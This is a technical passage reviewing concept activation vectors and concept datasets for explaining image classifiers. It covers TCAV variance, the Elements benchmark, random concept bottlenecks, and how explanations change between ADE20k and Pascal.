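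The inequality only sets an upper limit on the error. A projection trained on the swatches has an error of 16% on both swatches and outdoor animals, although the estimated divergence between these datasets is 0.68. The datasets differ in background, but this projection does not depend on it. A high divergence is therefore a reason to distrust a concept dataset until further checks, but it does not prove that the resulting direction is wrong.

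### Recognising a concept and using it

The bound concerns errors in recognising concepts, which Schmalwasser and colleagues call unfaithfulness. It does not cover whether the network uses the concepts.

The outdoor animals show this gap. Suppose they match the target data exactly, so the divergence is zero, and the CAV separates striped from other pictures with an AUC of 0.98. Then suppose the network is changed so that the zebra score is $1.0b$ and stripes have no influence on it. The CAV and its AUC stay the same, and the derivative falls only from 0.85 to 0.71. An analyst who saw 0.71 could not tell that stripes have no influence on the score.

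Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili found a related discrepancy in their network for captioned dogs and cats. No training picture of a dog had the caption "cat", so this caption should count against the class "dog". Yet the derivatives of the "dog" score in the direction of the "cat" caption, which TCAV uses, were all positive. Replacing the linear detector with one structured like the network's later layers gave similar results. When they instead used this more complex detector to recognise captions and compared its answers with the network's predictions, they obtained the correct relationship with a score of 0.96. The detector evidently recognised the caption well enough, and they attribute the failure to the derivative, which describes only the effect of a very small step and may be a poor guide to what happens when the whole caption changes.

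The test set was unusual because half of its pictures had the wrong caption, a mismatch that never appeared in training. Even so, the result suggests that successful recognition on the target inputs does not guarantee a correct TCAV score.

### Why more examples do not cure a mismatch

Two analyses from September 2025 describe how a CAV varies with the draw of examples. Schnoor and colleagues treat the CAV as a random vector whose distribution follows from the distributions of the concept and comparison inputs. For $n$ concept examples and $N$ comparison examples, all drawn independently, the difference of means has covariance

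$$\mathrm{Cov}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\Sigma_C + \frac{1}{N}\Sigma_0 ,$$

where $\Sigma_C$ and $\Sigma_0$ describe the spread of the activations within the two populations. Averaging $n$ independent activations divides their variance by $n$, and subtracting two independent averages adds their variances. The formula holds for any number of examples. Schnoor and colleagues also show that ridge regression, a common linear method with a penalty on large weights, approaches the same direction when the penalty is strong and the two sets are of equal size.

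Wenkmann and Garreau study a situation closer to everyday practice, in which labelled concept examples are scarce and comparison pictures are plentiful. They keep the $n$ concept examples fixed and let $N$ grow without limit. For a CAV $\beta_N$ from logistic regression, their main theorem states that

$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N - \beta_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma).$$

This is the basis of the $1/N$ rule. The CAV approaches a limit $\beta_\infty$ as the number of comparison pictures grows, and ten times as many pictures reduce its variance around that limit to a tenth. The theorem assumes, among other things, that this limit exists and that comparison activations lie on every side of the average concept example.

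Their experiments used values of $N$ from 10 to 300, with 50 CAVs at each value, and the variance did not always approach zero as $N$ grew. For one layer of CLIP, a model that links images with text, the fitted curve was $6.72/N + 0.079$. At 300 examples the $6.72/N$ term is about 0.022, so most of the fitted variance comes from the constant. The difference of means followed the $1/N$ rule most closely. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend it, with as many comparison pictures as practical, when an analyst needs a stable direction. For a stable TCAV score they recommend averaging several runs with modest comparison sets, because sensitivities near zero can still change sign.

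The concept examples also add variance to the CAV. In the stripes example, 50 pictures in each set give the unscaled CAV a variance of $1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04$ along each axis. Adding comparison pictures can at most halve this, because the term for the concept set remains. Wenkmann and Garreau leave this term out of their theorem by holding the concept set fixed. In a separate experiment, they found that adding concept examples generally made the CAV more stable too, but they caution that a larger set may still represent the concept poorly.

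Neither kind of enlargement moves the CAV towards the right direction if the examples come from the wrong source. Let $w^*$ be the direction that represents stripes at the target inputs. The error of an estimated CAV then has two parts:

$$\beta_N - w^* = (\beta_N - \beta_\infty) + (\beta_\infty - w^*).$$

More comparison pictures shrink the first part. The second part depends on the concept examples and the population of comparison pictures, not on $N$. More concept examples from the same source only bring their average closer to $\mu_C$, which includes whatever background that source has.

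With 50 pictures of striped animals outdoors and 50 comparison pictures, the derivative of the zebra score averages about 0.85, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. With 5,000 pictures in each set, the standard deviation falls to 0.004, but the average stays at 0.85, as far from 0.20 as before.

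## Experiments in which the true concepts are known

Measuring the error in a CAV requires a correct direction to compare it with, which researchers cannot get from ordinary photographs. Nobody has labelled every picture in a real target distribution for stripes, or knows in advance whether the network uses stripes at all. A strange TCAV score could come from a poor concept set or from a network that works strangely. Researchers therefore build their own datasets, in which they know what each picture contains and what the correct answer depends on.

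### Captions written into photographs

Kim and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind on the captioned images of zebras, cabs and cucumbers that they also used to test saliency maps. They trained four networks on captions with different noise levels, where the noise level is the probability that a random word replaced the correct one. They used each network's accuracy on images without captions as an approximate ground truth for the TCAV scores.

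For cabs, all four networks did well without captions, even the one whose training captions were always right, and the TCAV score of the image concept was high for all of them. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score of the image concept rose with the noise level.

This agreement is encouraging, but the test was easy in one respect. The concept set for "image" consisted of the class's own pictures, so the experiment tested whether moving towards typical cab pictures raises the cab score. For the caption concept, Kim and colleagues kept the caption and shuffled all the other pixels. The resulting pictures were unlike anything in training, yet the scores were still sensible, which counts a little against strictly requiring concept examples that match the training data. But they did not vary the source of either concept set, for instance by taking cabs from another collection,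 so the experiment cannot show how much a mismatch would distort the scores.

The ground truth was also rough. Pictures without captions were unfamiliar to a network trained only on captioned ones, and this could account for part of any drop in accuracy. The main limitation is that the accuracies rank the photograph and the caption by importance but do not show which direction in the activations represents either. The agreement also does not always hold. In Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili's experiment with captioned dogs and cats, TCAV's derivatives had the wrong sign.

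### The Elements dataset

Nicolson and colleagues created Elements to get closer to a full ground truth. A program draws simple objects on a plain background and gives each one a colour, a shape and a texture. The simple version has three colours (red, green and blue), four shapes (square, circle, triangle and plus) and three textures (spots, stripes and solid), which makes ten concepts and 36 kinds of object. Each picture contains four objects, which also vary in size, brightness and position. Because the program places every object, the concept labels contain no mistakes.

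The classes are combinations of concepts, such as "striped triangles", and a picture belongs to every class that at least one of its objects fits. A network cannot recognise striped triangles by checking separately for stripes and for a triangle, because these may belong to different objects. Nicolson and colleagues argue that a network can reach high accuracy only if it uses the concepts correctly. Theirs reached 99.98% validation accuracy on the standard version of the dataset, which has more colours and shapes than the simple version. For such a network, they know which concepts should raise the score of each class. When they tested "striped triangles" on the simple version, only stripes and triangle had high TCAV scores across several layers, as they should.

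Earlier artificial datasets gave less control than Elements. One of them, BIM, pastes objects into photographs of scenes, and the photographs make it hard to establish how each concept relates to the network's answer. CLEVR, a collection of rendered three-dimensional shapes, would have allowed the same tests, but each picture takes about 4 seconds to produce, compared with 0.004 seconds for Elements. This difference matters when every question needs its own training data and concept sets.

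Elements specifies what each picture contains and how those contents determine its class, but where a concept lies in the activations depends on what the network learns during training. Researchers therefore have to estimate even the "true" direction, though they can use as many correctly labelled pictures as they like.

### One concept, four sources of examples

Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements to test how the source of the concept examples affects a post-hoc concept bottleneck model. They trained a small network with five convolutional layers on pictures with several objects, froze it, and inserted the concept layer after the third convolution. The new task was to classify pictures with a single object, so the training and target distributions differed by design, as they often do when someone reuses a network.

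They learned each concept from four kinds of pictures, here illustrated with "red":

- The *target set* contains pictures from the new task, each with one red object.
- The *uniform set* contains pictures with several objects, all of them red.
- The *mixed set* contains pictures with several objects, at least one of them red.
- The *pattern set* contains visually different pictures, such as abstract patterns, that share only the concept label.

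They fitted a concept vector to the full training data of the single-object task, using the correct labels, and took its direction as the reference. They then measured the cosine between this reference and each learned vector, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. They also recorded how often the concept layer correctly classified a concept as present or absent, first on pictures like its own examples and then on the target pictures.

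Two final classifiers each used the concept scores to predict one of the 36 classes. One learned its weights from the target task in the usual way. The other applied the correct rule, for example that high scores for "red", "striped" and "square" mean a red striped square. This rule was fixed, so the classifier could not adjust to faulty scores. The table gives averages over the concepts.

| Concept set | Cosine with the reference | Concept accuracy on its own kind of picture | Concept accuracy on the target | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, correct rule |
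|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Uniform | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Mixed | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Pattern | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

With the pattern set, the correct rule identifies only about a fifth of the objects. Guessing would identify 1 in 36, or about 3%, so the scores retain some information, but far too little to be treated as measures of the concepts they are named after. The usual check, which tests the concept layer on held-out examples from the same source, would have missed this problem, because accuracy on those examples is 0.98. The pattern set also scores higher than the mixed set on this check, even though the mixed set does much better on the target pictures.

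The concept accuracies on the target also look better than they are. Each object has exactly three of the ten concepts, so a layer that always predicted "absent" would have an accuracy of 0.70. An accuracy of 0.77 is a small improvement over that baseline.

### A good direction with a bad threshold

By the same calculation, a layer that marked every concept absent would match the uniform set's concept accuracy of 0.70. But the uniform set's vectors point in almost exactly the same direction as the reference, and the correct rule reaches 0.99 when applied to the set's scores.

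A misplaced threshold would explain both results. Suppose every red object adds 1 to a picture's score along the "red" direction. A picture with four red objects scores 4 and a picture with none scores 0, so a classifier trained on such pictures puts its boundary near 2. A target picture with one red object scores 1, which is below the boundary, so the classifier labels it "not red". But its scores for green and blue are 0, so a rule that picks the colour with the highest score still finds the right one. Schmalwasser and colleagues do not discuss this explanation, but it fits their numbers closely.

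How much this error matters depends on how the vector is used. A TCAV score uses only the direction $v$, not the offset $b$, so the uniform set should work about as well as the target set. The error would be serious in a bottleneck model that reports each concept as present or absent, because the model would report that a picture of a red square contains neither red nor a square.

The exact accuracies are somewhat uncertain, because an appendix to the same paper lists errors on the target of 0.50 for the uniform set, 0.32 for the mixed set and 0.49 for the pattern set, whereas the accuracies above imply errors of 0.30, 0.11 and 0.23. The paper does not explain the difference, but the three sets rank in the same order in both versions.

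### Matching the training data or the target

The mixed set comes closest to the network's training data. If the colours are equally common and independent, about 80% of training pictures with four objects contain at least one red object, while only about 1% contain four red ones. Someone following the advice to match the training distribution would therefore choose the mixed set, even though it gives a clearly worse direction than the target set.

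The example pictures did not need to resemble the target pictures either, at least for learning the direction. Pictures with four red objects look quite unlike pictures with one, yet the vectors learned from them match the reference as well as those learned from the target pictures. The uniform set also has the advantage of showing the concept strongly and consistently while shapes and textures vary. In the mixed set, a single red object may have to stand out against three others, and the concept layer's accuracy is only 0.82 even on pictures of that kind. Pahde and colleagues argue that a classifier tilts its boundary to cancel unrelated variation. This may explain the mixed set's poor direction, since there is more variation to cancel when the other objects may be anything, but the experiment does not isolate this cause.

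The comparison also favours the target set, because both the reference and the accuracies in the last three columns come from target pictures. This is appropriate for explaining predictions on single objects, but it doesn't show which set would best explain the network's predictions on pictures with several objects, where the mixed set might do better.

Another result makes the cosines harder to interpret. Schmalwasser and colleagues also trained a different type of bottleneck on target pictures, using the correct labels with random errors added to 25% of them. Its concept accuracy on the target was 0.98, and the correct rule also reached 0.98, even though the bottleneck's vectors were almost at right angles to the "true" ones, with an average cosine with the reference of only 0.02.

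This can happen when a concept changes more than one activation. If red raises two activations together, a detector can use either one alone. The directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ then work equally well for detecting red, although their cosine is 0. They are not interchangeable in TCAV, however. If the class score increases with the first activation and doesn't depend on the second, its derivative is positive along $(1, 0)$ and zero along $(0, 1)$.

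Even on artificial data there may be no single correct direction, so a low cosine alone does not prove that a vector fails to recognise its concept. The evidence against the pattern set is the low cosine together with the correct rule's drop to 0.21. The evidence against the mixed set is weaker, because its vectors recognise the concepts fairly well and the experiment did not calculate their TCAV scores.

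### Estimating the damage without concept labels

The error bound from domain adaptation suggested that a domain discriminator could warn of a bad concept set in advance. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this by letting each of the four kinds of Elements pictures serve in turn as the source of concept examples and as the target. For every pairing and every concept, they followed the same steps:

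1. They took pictures with the concept from the source and pictures without it from the target, and trained a CAV on them.
2. They trained a linear discriminator to tell the activations of these pictures from those of ordinary target pictures, and converted its error rate into a divergence.
3. They measured the CAV's error on held-out pictures of its own kind and on target pictures, and recorded the gap between the two.

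The correlation between divergence and gap was above 0.9. The pattern set had the highest divergences and the largest gaps throughout, while sets paired with themselves had divergences close to zero. Among the mismatched pairings, the uniform and mixed sets had the lowest divergence, as expected, because every picture whose objects are all red also contains at least one red object.

The procedure was repeated with real photographs from Broden and CUB, a collection of bird pictures with labelled body parts and colours. Some concepts had different names in the two collections and had to be matched, such as "bill" in CUB and "beak" in Broden. The correlation was above 0.85, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because two collections allow only four pairings and two of those match a collection with itself. Since the procedure averages over concepts within each pairing, a high correlation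 shows little more than that mismatched pairings do worse than matched ones.

The design also makes part of the relationship likely from the outset. In a mismatched pairing, the CAV also captures the differences between the two collections, and the discriminator can detect the same differences. The result is therefore most relevant to analysts who mix sources in this way, which is common when the target pictures have no concept labels.

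The divergence also predicts errors in recognising a concept, including errors caused only by the threshold. A discriminator should easily tell pictures with four objects from pictures with one, so an analyst might reject the uniform set even though its direction is as good as any other set's. Rejecting it would be sound for a bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts, but for TCAV it could discard usable examples.

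### How a trained classifier hides the damage

The trained classifier in the table reaches 1.00 with every concept set, including the one with which the correct rule fails. It learns its weights after the concept layer is in place, so it can compensate for scores that don't measure the concepts they are named after.

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested concept layers that had no meaning. They filled the layer with random numbers, scaled each row to length one, froze it, and trained only the final linear classifier. They did this on Elements, CUB, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. As the number of random "concepts" grew, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Layers of the same size with named concepts, whether from Broden or from automatic labelling, were only marginally more accurate.

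The final classifier can do this by rebuilding the original activations, and the algebra is short. If activations of $d$ numbers vary in only $m$ independent ways, each can be written as $a = Uz$, where $z$ is a list of $m$ numbers and the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length one. A random matrix $P$ turns each activation into $K$ concept scores,

$$c = Pa = (PU)z .$$

If $K$ is at least $m$, the pseudoinverse $(PU)^\dagger$, which generalises the ordinary inverse to matrices that are not square, almost certainly recovers the activation exactly:

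$$a = U(PU)^\dagger c .$$

This step and the original classifier are both linear, so a single linear layer can carry them out together.

A small case shows the calculation. Let the activations have three numbers with $a_3 = a_1 + a_2$ for every picture, so that only two can vary freely, and let the original class score be $a_1 + 2a_3$. Two arbitrary mixtures serve as concepts:

$$c_1 = a_1 + a_2 + a_3, \qquad c_2 = a_1 - a_2 + 2a_3 .$$

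Solving these equations gives $a_1 = 0.5c_2 - 0.25c_1$ and $a_3 = 0.5c_1$, so the class score equals $0.75c_1 + 0.5c_2$. For the activation $(1, 2, 3)$, $c_1 = 6$ and $c_2 = 5$, so the new formula gives $4.5 + 2.5 = 7$, which matches the original score. If someone named $c_1$ "yellow belly" and $c_2$ "black crown", the model would appear to classify the bird by its belly and crown, with weights of 0.75 and 0.5.

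Real activations do not lie exactly on such a flat subspace. If they lie near a curved surface of low dimension, as some earlier studies suggest, then by a related theorem random projections still approximately preserve the distances between activations. The number of projections needed grows linearly with the dimension of the surface but only logarithmically with $d$. In that case, a linear classifier may not be able to undo the mixing exactly. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a linear decoder to rebuild the activations from the random scores. As they added projections, the decoder's error fell steadily and accuracy rose.

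Named concepts do not prevent this. Even when the concept layer came from target pictures and recognised every concept, the trained classifier used information in the scores beyond the concepts themselves, according to a measure of information leakage. The correct rule gives a more informative test because it cannot adapt to the scores, but someone must know how the concepts determine the class. In Elements, the rule is known by construction. A birdwatcher could write a rough rule for many species, but no exact rule exists for a class such as "bedroom".

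### From coloured shapes to large networks

The network in these experiments is tiny by current standards and was trained only on images of coloured shapes, so nothing in its training required a useful response to abstract patterns. A network trained on millions of varied photographs, including ones of striped animals, clothes and flags, may represent stripes more consistently across sources. In that case, Elements would exaggerate the effect of a mismatch.

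In other ways the dataset is too easy. Its labels are perfect, and its task requires all ten concepts, so a successful network must represent them. With other networks, an analyst may ask about a concept the network never learned. In the simple version, each combination of colour, shape and texture is equally common, whereas real photographs contain correlations that let a concept vector pick up the concept's background. It is hard to tell which of these differences has the larger effect, so the cosines of 0.57 and 0.47 should not be used as estimates for other networks.

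Nicolson and colleagues repeated several tests on ResNet-50, a much larger standard image classifier trained on ImageNet, and also found that TCAV scores from different layers contradicted one another, at a broadly similar rate. The experiment with bird photographs partly checks the effect of the source of the examples in a medium-sized network, but it tested only whether the vectors recognised their concepts. Without a reference direction, an analyst studying a large network can at best compare vectors learned from different collections. This can show that two vectors for the same concept disagree, but not which of them is closer to the truth.

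## One image classifier explained with different concept datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues made what was, as far as they knew, the first comparison of this kind, in the study behind the advice to match concept examples to the training data. They explained a photograph classifier, a ResNet18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) trained on the Places365 collection to assign each picture to one of 365 scenes, such as "bedroom" or "corn field". They kept the network the same and changed only the concept dataset, from ADE20k, with 19,733 pictures, to Pascal, with 10,103.

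Both collections label objects and parts of objects. Both also belong to Broden, the concept dataset that researchers use most, along with two collections of surfaces and textures. Any disagreement between the first two is therefore a disagreement within Broden.

### One scene, two lists of concepts

The simplest of the three methods is a regression that predicts the network's answers from human concept labels, without using the activations. The table shows the concepts with the largest weights for five of the ten scenes that Ramaswamy and colleagues picked at random.

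| Scene | Explained with ADE20k | Explained with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Ice-hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |
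| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

The two lists share exactly one concept for eight of the ten scenes and none for the other two, the hockey arena and the legislative chamber.

The Pascal list for the hockey arena may describe Pascal correctly, even though it looks absurd. A regression can use only concepts that occur in its pictures. If the network assigns few Pascal pictures to "hockey arena", the weights depend on whatever those few show. Ramaswamy and colleagues do not report how many there were. A small part of the disagreement also comes from differences in naming. For a hardware store, the ADE20k list contains "shelf" and the Pascal list contains "shelves".

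### Neurons with two names

Network Dissection looks inside the network. For each neuron, it marks the regions of the pictures where the neuron responds strongly and compares them with the regions that people have labelled with a concept. The score is the intersection over union,

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area in both regions}}{\text{area in at least one of them}} .$$

The neuron gets the name of the concept with the highest score, provided that the score exceeds 0.04.

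In the last hidden layer, 123 neurons passed this threshold with both collections. Neuron 9 got similar names, "plant" with ADE20k and "potted plant" with Pascal. But neuron 239 was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal, and neuron 257 was named "tent" and "bus". Ramaswamy and colleagues report 60 neurons with very different names in the main text but list 69 in the appendix. They do not explain the discrepancy, though either figure is about half of the 123. The count also depends on judgement. In the longer list, they treat "computer" and "TV monitor" as similar, but "car" and "bus" as radically different.

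Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, in which case both names could be right. To check this, Ramaswamy and colleagues also scored each of the 69 neurons on the concept it had been assigned from the other collection. Only 7 exceeded 0.04 for both concepts, so the researchers rejected this explanation.

The check is weakened by differences between the datasets' labels. For 18 of the 69 neurons, the Pascal name was "bus", "airplane" or "train", which ADE20k labels "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train". All 18 score exactly 0 for the Pascal name on ADE20k, but a search for that name would probably find nothing there, whatever the neuron responds to. Some of these neurons may therefore respond to both concepts.

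### Concept vectors almost at right angles

For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues chose 32 concepts that appear in more than 1% of the pictures. For each concept, they trained one CAV on each collection, using logistic regression on the activations of the last hidden layer. They then measured how well each CAV recognised its concept in held-out pictures from its own collection, and computed the cosine between the two CAVs for each concept. The table shows six of the concepts and the mean of all 32.

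| Concept | AUC on ADE20k | AUC on Pascal | Cosine between the two CAVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.966 | 0.930 | 0.267 |
| Person | 0.922 | 0.921 | 0.253 |
| Sky | 0.989 | 0.798 | 0.104 |
| Chair | 0.905 | 0.896 | 0.034 |
| Sofa | 0.959 | 0.912 | −0.009 |
| Rock | 0.926 | 0.828 | −0.024 |
| Mean of all 32 | 0.920 | 0.881 | 0.087 |

The paper's text gives the average cosine as 0.078. That is the median of the 32 values, which probably explains the second figure.

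A cosine of 0.087 corresponds to an angle of 85 degrees. The layer has 512 neurons, and two random directions in a space of that size have a cosine between about −0.09 and 0.09 in 95% of cases. So 18 of the 32 pairs agree no better than random directions might. But 29 of the 32 cosines are positive, so the two collections agree slightly overall.

Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors but did not calculate TCAV scores. A rough estimate of how often the scores would match is possible because each scene has a single gradient at this layer, so every TCAV score is 0 or 1. If the gradients of the 365 scenes pointed in random directions, two CAVs at 85 degrees would give the same score for only 53% of scenes. Real gradients are not random, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

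A low cosine does not show which of the two CAVs is wrong, if either is. They may have picked up different backgrounds, as in the stripes example, or both may detect the concept, as in the Elements experiments. Testing the ADE20k vectors on Pascal pictures, and vice versa, would have helped distinguish these cases, but the paper reports no such test. The AUC cannot distinguish them either. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that both established and new ways of training CAVs give misaligned vectors, and it advises against choosing a layer by accuracy.

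### How much of the disagreement is chance

Two CAVs trained on different halves of ADE20k would also differ somewhat. The study does not include this comparison as a control, so it cannot show how much of the observed difference comes from the choice of dataset rather than from which examples were sampled.

The random draw of comparison examples can have a large effect, as an older experiment shows. In *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) trained CAVs for "fins", "tail" and "fur" and used them to retrieve pictures of sharks and cats from 20 ImageNet classes. They repeated this with 50 random seeds, which changed the comparison examples, in this case random numbers fed into the network in place of photographs. With VGG16, a standard image classifier, the "tail" vector retrieved between 18% and 86% of the cat pictures, depending on the seed. With a ResNet18, the range was 3%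 to 85%.

Their remedy is to change every input very slightly in the direction that strengthens the network's own prediction, which pushes the two groups of activations apart, and then average the vectors from ten classifiers. For "tail" in VGG16, mean recall rose from 52% to 81%, and its standard deviation fell from 20.9 to 6.4 percentage points. The figures need some caution because the results for "fur" are identical to two decimal places for VGG16 and another network, AlexNet, so one of the two sets is presumably a copying error. The remedy cannot remove a background that the concept pictures share.

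Soni and colleagues had small concept sets and used noise for comparison, which probably made their vectors less stable than those of Ramaswamy and colleagues. Chance could still affect the latter's vectors for the rarer concepts in Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained on 60% of each collection, or about 6,000 Pascal pictures, so a concept that appears in 1% of them has only about 60 examples. But a lack of examples is a poor explanation for the cosine of 0.034 between the two "chair" vectors, because chairs appear in 13.5% of Pascal pictures and 16.7% of ADE20k pictures, which gives roughly 800 and 2,000 training examples.

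In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) directly measured how much neuron names depend on which pictures are sampled. They took 100 random samples, with replacement, from one collection and named the neurons of a ResNet-50 again with each sample. The names were fairly stable with Network Dissection but varied more with *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which needs no labelled pictures because it uses a vision-language model to match neurons with words from any list. Ramaswamy and colleagues used Network Dissection, so resampling alone probably doesn't explain why half of their neurons changed names.

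Yan and colleagues also derived a limit on this kind of error. Suppose an analyst scores a neuron against every name on a list $C$, using $n$ independently drawn pictures and the simplest measure, the share of pictures on which neuron and concept agree. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every score on the list lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. For 1,000 names, 10,103 pictures and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 0.023. The limit is looser for intersection over union, because only pictures in which the neuron responds or the concept appears count towards $n$.

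This guarantee assumes that all the pictures come from a single population. As with CAVs, more examples would therefore not remove a mismatch between ADE20k and Pascal. Neuron 239 could be consistently labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

The same work comes closest to a test on a newer architecture, the vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The most frequent name from *CLIP-Dissect* recurred in 66.9% of the samples for a ResNet-50 and in 51.2% for the transformer ViT-B/16, so newer networks are not obviously easier to name consistently. But Yan and colleagues resampled one dataset rather than switching to another, and nobody appears to have published the two-dataset comparison on a vision transformer. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested each method on only one network, which they name as a limitation.

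### How the two collections differ

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations differ because concepts appear at different rates in the datasets. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but 0.5% of ADE20k images, and "dog" is among the main concepts for "corn field" only in the Pascal explanation. "Wall" and "floor" also differ widely in frequency, and they appear in some explanations only when ADE20k is used.

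Differences in frequency cannot be the whole cause, since "chair" is almost equally common in both collections. Pictures with the same label also differ between the collections. Pascal's bedrooms tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room in view, while ADE20k shows whole bedrooms. Pascal's tree farms contain people, unlike ADE20k's. A CAV for "bed" trained on Pascal could therefore also respond to sleeping dogs. This explanation is plausible, but Ramaswamy and colleagues did not test it, for example by selecting pictures so that every concept was equally common in both collections.

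The mixture of sources in Broden also affects its texture concepts. *CoProNN* (2024), which explains classifications of ImageNet animals, examined three of them. The pictures for "striped" were patches of tigers, fish and other animals, while those for "dotted" and "chequered" showed clothes and materials or came from drawing software. An analyst who uses these sets to test whether stripes or dots matter more for classifying an animal is therefore also comparing pictures of animals with pictures of cloth.

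*CoProNN* reports that Broden's concepts represented the animal classes poorly with its own method, TCAV and IBD (interpretable basis decomposition, which splits a prediction into contributions from concept vectors and a remainder). Pictures from an image generator prompted with Broden's concept names were no better. Choosing such general concepts was therefore part of the problem for these classes, and better pictures of the same concepts might not have solved it.

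### Can a concept dataset stand in for the training data?

Ramaswamy and colleagues propose a simple test of how closely a concept dataset resembles the training data. The steps are as follows:

1. Run the network on the concept dataset and record the scene it predicts for each picture.
2. Erase the weights of the network's last layer and leave everything before it unchanged.
3. Train a new last layer on the concept dataset to reproduce the recorded predictions.
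4. Measure how often the new layer gives the same answer as the old one.

The old weights would score 100%, so any lower score shows that the concept dataset does not contain enough information to recover them. The new layer agreed with the old one on 63.7% of pictures with Pascal and 75.7% with ADE20k. For comparison, agreement was 89.3% when the same test was applied to a bird classifier using test pictures from its own collection, CUB, where training and test data should be alike.

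They treat these figures as upper bounds on how much of the network a concept-based explanation can capture, because such an explanation uses only a short list of concepts, whereas the new layer receives the full activations. If even the new layer cannot imitate the network on these pictures, a formula made of concepts should do worse. "Upper bound" is a little strong, because a different way of training the layer might recover more.

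The two collections also differ in size, so the test can't isolate the effect of resemblance. If the new layer learned from 60% of each collection, Pascal provided about 17 pictures per scene on average and ADE20k about 32. ADE20k might score higher for that reason alone. The bird classifier distinguishes only 200 classes, which makes its task easier, and even with matching data it fell more than 10 points short of full agreement. A fairer comparison would use equal numbers of pictures and include a sample from Places365.

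Ramaswamy and colleagues show that the choice of concept dataset changes the explanation. Their recommendation to match the concept dataset to the training distribution is a reasonable inference from the results, but they did not test it. They could have done so by including a concept dataset drawn from Places365, the classifier's training data. The study also has no independent measure of which explanation is more faithful.

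They also warn against following this advice by labelling concepts in the training set itself, which "may lead to overfitting". They don't go into detail, but one likely reason is that a network fits its training pictures more closely than new ones, so its activations for the training pictures may be untypical. New pictures from the same source would avoid this.

### Concepts the network never learned as classes

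In a more recent experiment, *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) tested whether pictures of one concept produce similar activations in two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2. They used 100 pictures each of three concepts that are among ImageNet's classes (cats, dogs and cars) and two that are not (microscope images and rangoli, a South Asian art form of geometric and floral patterns).

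They scaled each picture's activation so that its numbers add up to 1, and called the result $P$. The average activation for the concept, scaled in the same way, gave a reference pattern $Q$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a picture departs from this pattern:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k P_k \log\frac{P_k}{Q_k} .$$

It is 0 if the two patterns are identical and grows as they diverge.

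Pictures of cats, dogs and cars diverged little from their own average patterns. Rangoli and microscope images diverged much more, so their averages describe the individual pictures less well. The networks' predictions for these images were also more scattered, with the five most frequent covering only 37 to 63% of them, compared with 89 to 99% of the pictures of cats, dogs and cars.

This matters for concept sets because a difference-of-means CAV relies on the average activation of the examples. If the examples have little in common inside the network, their average may represent few of them. But Ponde and colleagues did not train any CAVs, and a linear classifier might still separate rangoli from other photographs very well. Microscope images may also vary more among themselves than cat images do. Ponde and colleagues used 100 pictures per concept and describe their findings as indicative.

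They also changed the source of the pictures while keeping the concept. Turkish street pictures differed more from a pattern made with Indian street pictures than other Indian pictures did, but standing cats matched the pattern for sleeping cats about as well as sleeping cats themselves. An analyst could use the same measure to see which differences between a concept set and the target pictures the network detects. But the street pictures came from separate public collections, so differences in how people took them may explain part of the shift.

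### Concepts harder to learn than the scenes they explain

Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" assumes that the network first recognises the bed and then infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this is implausible if beds are harder to recognise than bedrooms. To test whether concepts are harder to recognise than the classes they explain, they trained a linear detector for each Broden concept on the activations of a ResNet18 and compared the detectors' performance with the scene classifier's performance on its classes.

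They measured average precision, which is high if a detector ranks the pictures with the concept above the rest. They calculated every score as if the concept appeared in one picture out of 365, as a scene class would on average, because rare concepts usually get lower scores. At this rate, a high score is hard to reach. Suppose a detector finds half of the pictures with the concept and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 36,500 pictures, it flags 50 of the 100 with the concept and 364 without it, so only 12% of the flagged pictures contain the concept. A concept can therefore have a good AUC but low average precision.

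The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For CUB, it was 2.3% for concepts such as the colour of a body part and 65.9% for the bird species. Ramaswamy and colleagues then looked at the five concepts that IBD ranked most important for each of ten random scenes. For every scene, at least one of them was harder to learn than the scene itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, more than any of its five concepts: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

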